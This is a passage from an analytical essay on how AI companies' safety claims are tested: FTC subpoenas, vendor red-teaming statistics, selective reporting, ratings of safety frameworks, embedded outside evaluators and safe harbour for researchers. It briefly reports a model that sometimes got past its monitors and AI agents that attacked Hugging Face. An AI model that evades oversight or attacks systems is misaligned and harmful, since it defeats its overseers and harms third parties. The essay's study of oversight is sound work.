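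The same standard could apply to claims about adversarial testing. A company can easily support "We attack every new version before release" with dated records, but a test report can't support "Our assistant can't leak your data," because that claim covers every attack anyone might try.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, an inquiry it had opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Keith (2026) reported the next day in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violations.

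Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it also wants some of the companies' marketing materials. With both, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with their own test results. According to an unnamed source, the FTC also plans to send demands to third parties. If these include testing companies, the FTC may find records of a fault outside the developer's own files. The FTC declined to comment further. Its subpoenas are requests for evidence, so they don't show that either company deceived anyone.

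### What ASAPP's tests could support

ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, made testing a selling point when it launched Continuous Red Teaming in May 2026. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes automated attacks that cover more than 50 types of vulnerability. ASAPP uses automated graders to judge the results and records the attack success rate for each model update. The company says this testing gives customers the real-time data they need to trust their AI.

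These measurements could support the claim that a new version resists a certain set of attacks at least as well as the previous one, but only if ASAPP used the same attacks and grader for both versions and made enough attempts to detect a difference. The announcement gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so it mainly shows that ASAPP has a testing programme.

A test can also cover 50 types of attack without testing each one thoroughly. If a vendor makes 20 independent attempts at each type and all 1,000 fail, the rule of three puts the average success rate below about 0.3%. But for any single type, such as leaking one customer's data to another, 20 failed attempts only rule out a success rate above about 14%. An agent that leaked data in 5% of such attacks would pass that part of the test more than a third of the time.

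ASAPP says its automated graders minimise human bias, but it would still need to check them against human verdicts. It also claims that its system fixes weaknesses automatically in real time. To support that, it would have to show that repaired agents resist new attacks of the same kind and still help ordinary customers.

Khash Kiani, ASAPP's head of security, says buyers need "more than a vendor's word". He is right, but a vendor that designs, runs and grades its own tests still asks buyers to take its word for the results. ASAPP could let buyers rerun a sample of the attacks, or let an outside team choose new ones.

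ASAPP cites no evidence that publishing results makes buyers trust a product more. Polls on AI don't provide that evidence either. CBS News cites one in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but that measures general concern. Researchers could test the claim by giving purchasing staff the same product description with a strong test report, a weak one or none. If the weak report raised their trust as much as the strong one, vendors would have little commercial reason to test well.

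### Embarrassing faults and grave ones

A company worried about its reputation may first fix the faults people are most likely to notice. Suppose the contractor has time to repair only one of two faults before term. The helper swears at pupils about ten times a year, and each incident costs the contractor $2,000 in complaints and lost sales but does the pupil perhaps $100 worth of harm. The helper also gives bad advice about mixing chemicals, which has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident with $5 million in losses. Because victims would often fail to trace the accident to the helper, the contractor expects to pay only a tenth of that.

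The swearing costs the contractor $20,000 a year but does pupils only $1,000 worth of harm. The chemical advice costs the contractor only $5,000 a year but does an average of $50,000 worth of harm. The contractor will therefore save more by fixing the swearing. It would fix the chemical advice instead if it expected to pay more than 40% of the victims' losses. Stronger liability could therefore correct the priorities that reputation creates, at least for harms that victims can trace.

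There is some evidence of this effect. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found that red teams favour risks that have caused public controversy. The timing of outside tests may be another sign. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, inside the company. Concern for reputation could explain this, since the final version is the one the public sees. But that version is also the easiest to give to outsiders. Apollo is itself an evaluator, so it has an interest in getting more access.

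However, developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, not on swearing. Grave failures can also be very embarrassing, as the attack on Hugging Face was, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards. So reputation probably shifts effort towards whatever the public has recently noticed, which may be trivial or serious. The greater danger is that companies neglect grave risks that haven't caused a scandal yet. Comparing the hours developers spend on each kind of harm before and after a scandal would test whether effort shifts in this way.

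### What companies choose to publish

Selective reporting can make a good test misleading even if every published word is true. As before, a clean result from one team that breaks 90% of leaky helpers and 10% of acceptable ones has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Suppose the contractor hires ten such teams, working independently, and publishes one clean result if it gets any, and nothing else. A leaky helper has about a 65% chance of producing at least one clean result, and an acceptable helper is almost certain to. The published result then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, which makes it weak evidence. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine teams will greatly overestimate its value.

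Developers can prevent this by listing every outside test they commission, including those whose results they don't publish. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

System cards contain unflattering results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes got past its monitors, and that Apollo couldn't draw a firm conclusion from its tests. Cards more often omit details readers need to interpret the results, such as the number of attempts and how well the testers have done at finding known faults.

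Developers have also controlled what outside testers publish themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model (METR, 2025) and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Both times, it worked under nondisclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the second post. METR disclosed the approval requirement in both posts, and the requirement doesn't prove that OpenAI removed anything unfavourable. But readers can't know what METR would have written without it.

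### Rating the safety frameworks

Independent ratings could harm the reputations of companies that make vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably by copying each other.

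The companies scored low on some of the problems that matter most in deciding whether to deploy. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks nobody has identified yet. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken its promise.

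These scores rate companies' written commitments, not what they do. A company could test its models carefully but describe the process vaguely, or write an excellent policy and ignore it. The criteria adapt practices from aviation and nuclear power, using an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the paper. Someone with a different view of good risk management might weight them differently. Companies have also revised their frameworks since they were scored.

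Precise promises raise a company's rating but can also increase its liability. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might prefer vague wording such as "may consider". A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would weaken this incentive, because a company couldn't avoid liability by promising almost nothing.

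### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a much narrower role.

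On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four research organisations as evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators' terms vary considerably, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions that METR may criticise publicly |
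| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and conversations with approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and their records | Controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

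The restrictions could keep important findings from the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and if Transluce found a similar danger in an internal-only model, it couldn't publish the result. It could still tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. If Anthropic ran a sensitive investigation through its lawyers, legal privilege might keep the findings even from METR.

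Access to what staff say is another difficulty at OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from internal critics. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

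Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the evaluators published support much of the article's criticism.

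The longer stays are an improvement. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. Apollo's team of six will have four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce will have six weeks from early December.

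### An evaluator that disagreed

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn from an evaluator even when they can't see the evidence. In August, Anthropic reported that the risks from its models doing AI research were low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR began this assessment before its embedded work.

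According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it sounded more certain than the private one. Readers would have had little chance of noticing the difference without METR's access.

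Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help other companies accelerate too. That is a good reason to keep technical methods secret, but a company could also use it to hide embarrassing facts. A second evaluator with the same access could check whether the redactions were justified without publishing anything.

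### Who pays and who chooses

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI either. Refusing payment removes one motive for leniency, but the evaluators still depend on the companies for access. A company might deny them access after a harsh report, so METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of its independence.

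Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that several evaluators have signed an open letter against such commercial ties. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists economic and operational independence among Anthropic's requirements for evaluators. Accenture can survive without Anthropic's fee, but it has an interest in its partner's success. Goodfire's independence is also limited, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work.

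A fund that all developers pay into could reduce these conflicts if someone other than the developers chose the evaluator for each company. An insurer would have a different interest, because it pays when an insured product fails. If it charged less for products that resisted attack in tests, it would eventually learn from its claims whether test results predict losses. But it would need claims from many comparable products, and these products change every few weeks.

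Researchers who test a company's AI system without an invitation are the most independent, but they have the least protection. Jailbreaking a chatbot usually breaks its terms of use, so the company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for harmful advice.

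In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting faults. In 2025 Longpre and others also proposed standard fault reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer. Companies would need to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers, and Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help vet applicants. Researchers would also need the right to publish after a fixed period, because a company could otherwise delay publication indefinitely and keep a fault secret without suing anyone.
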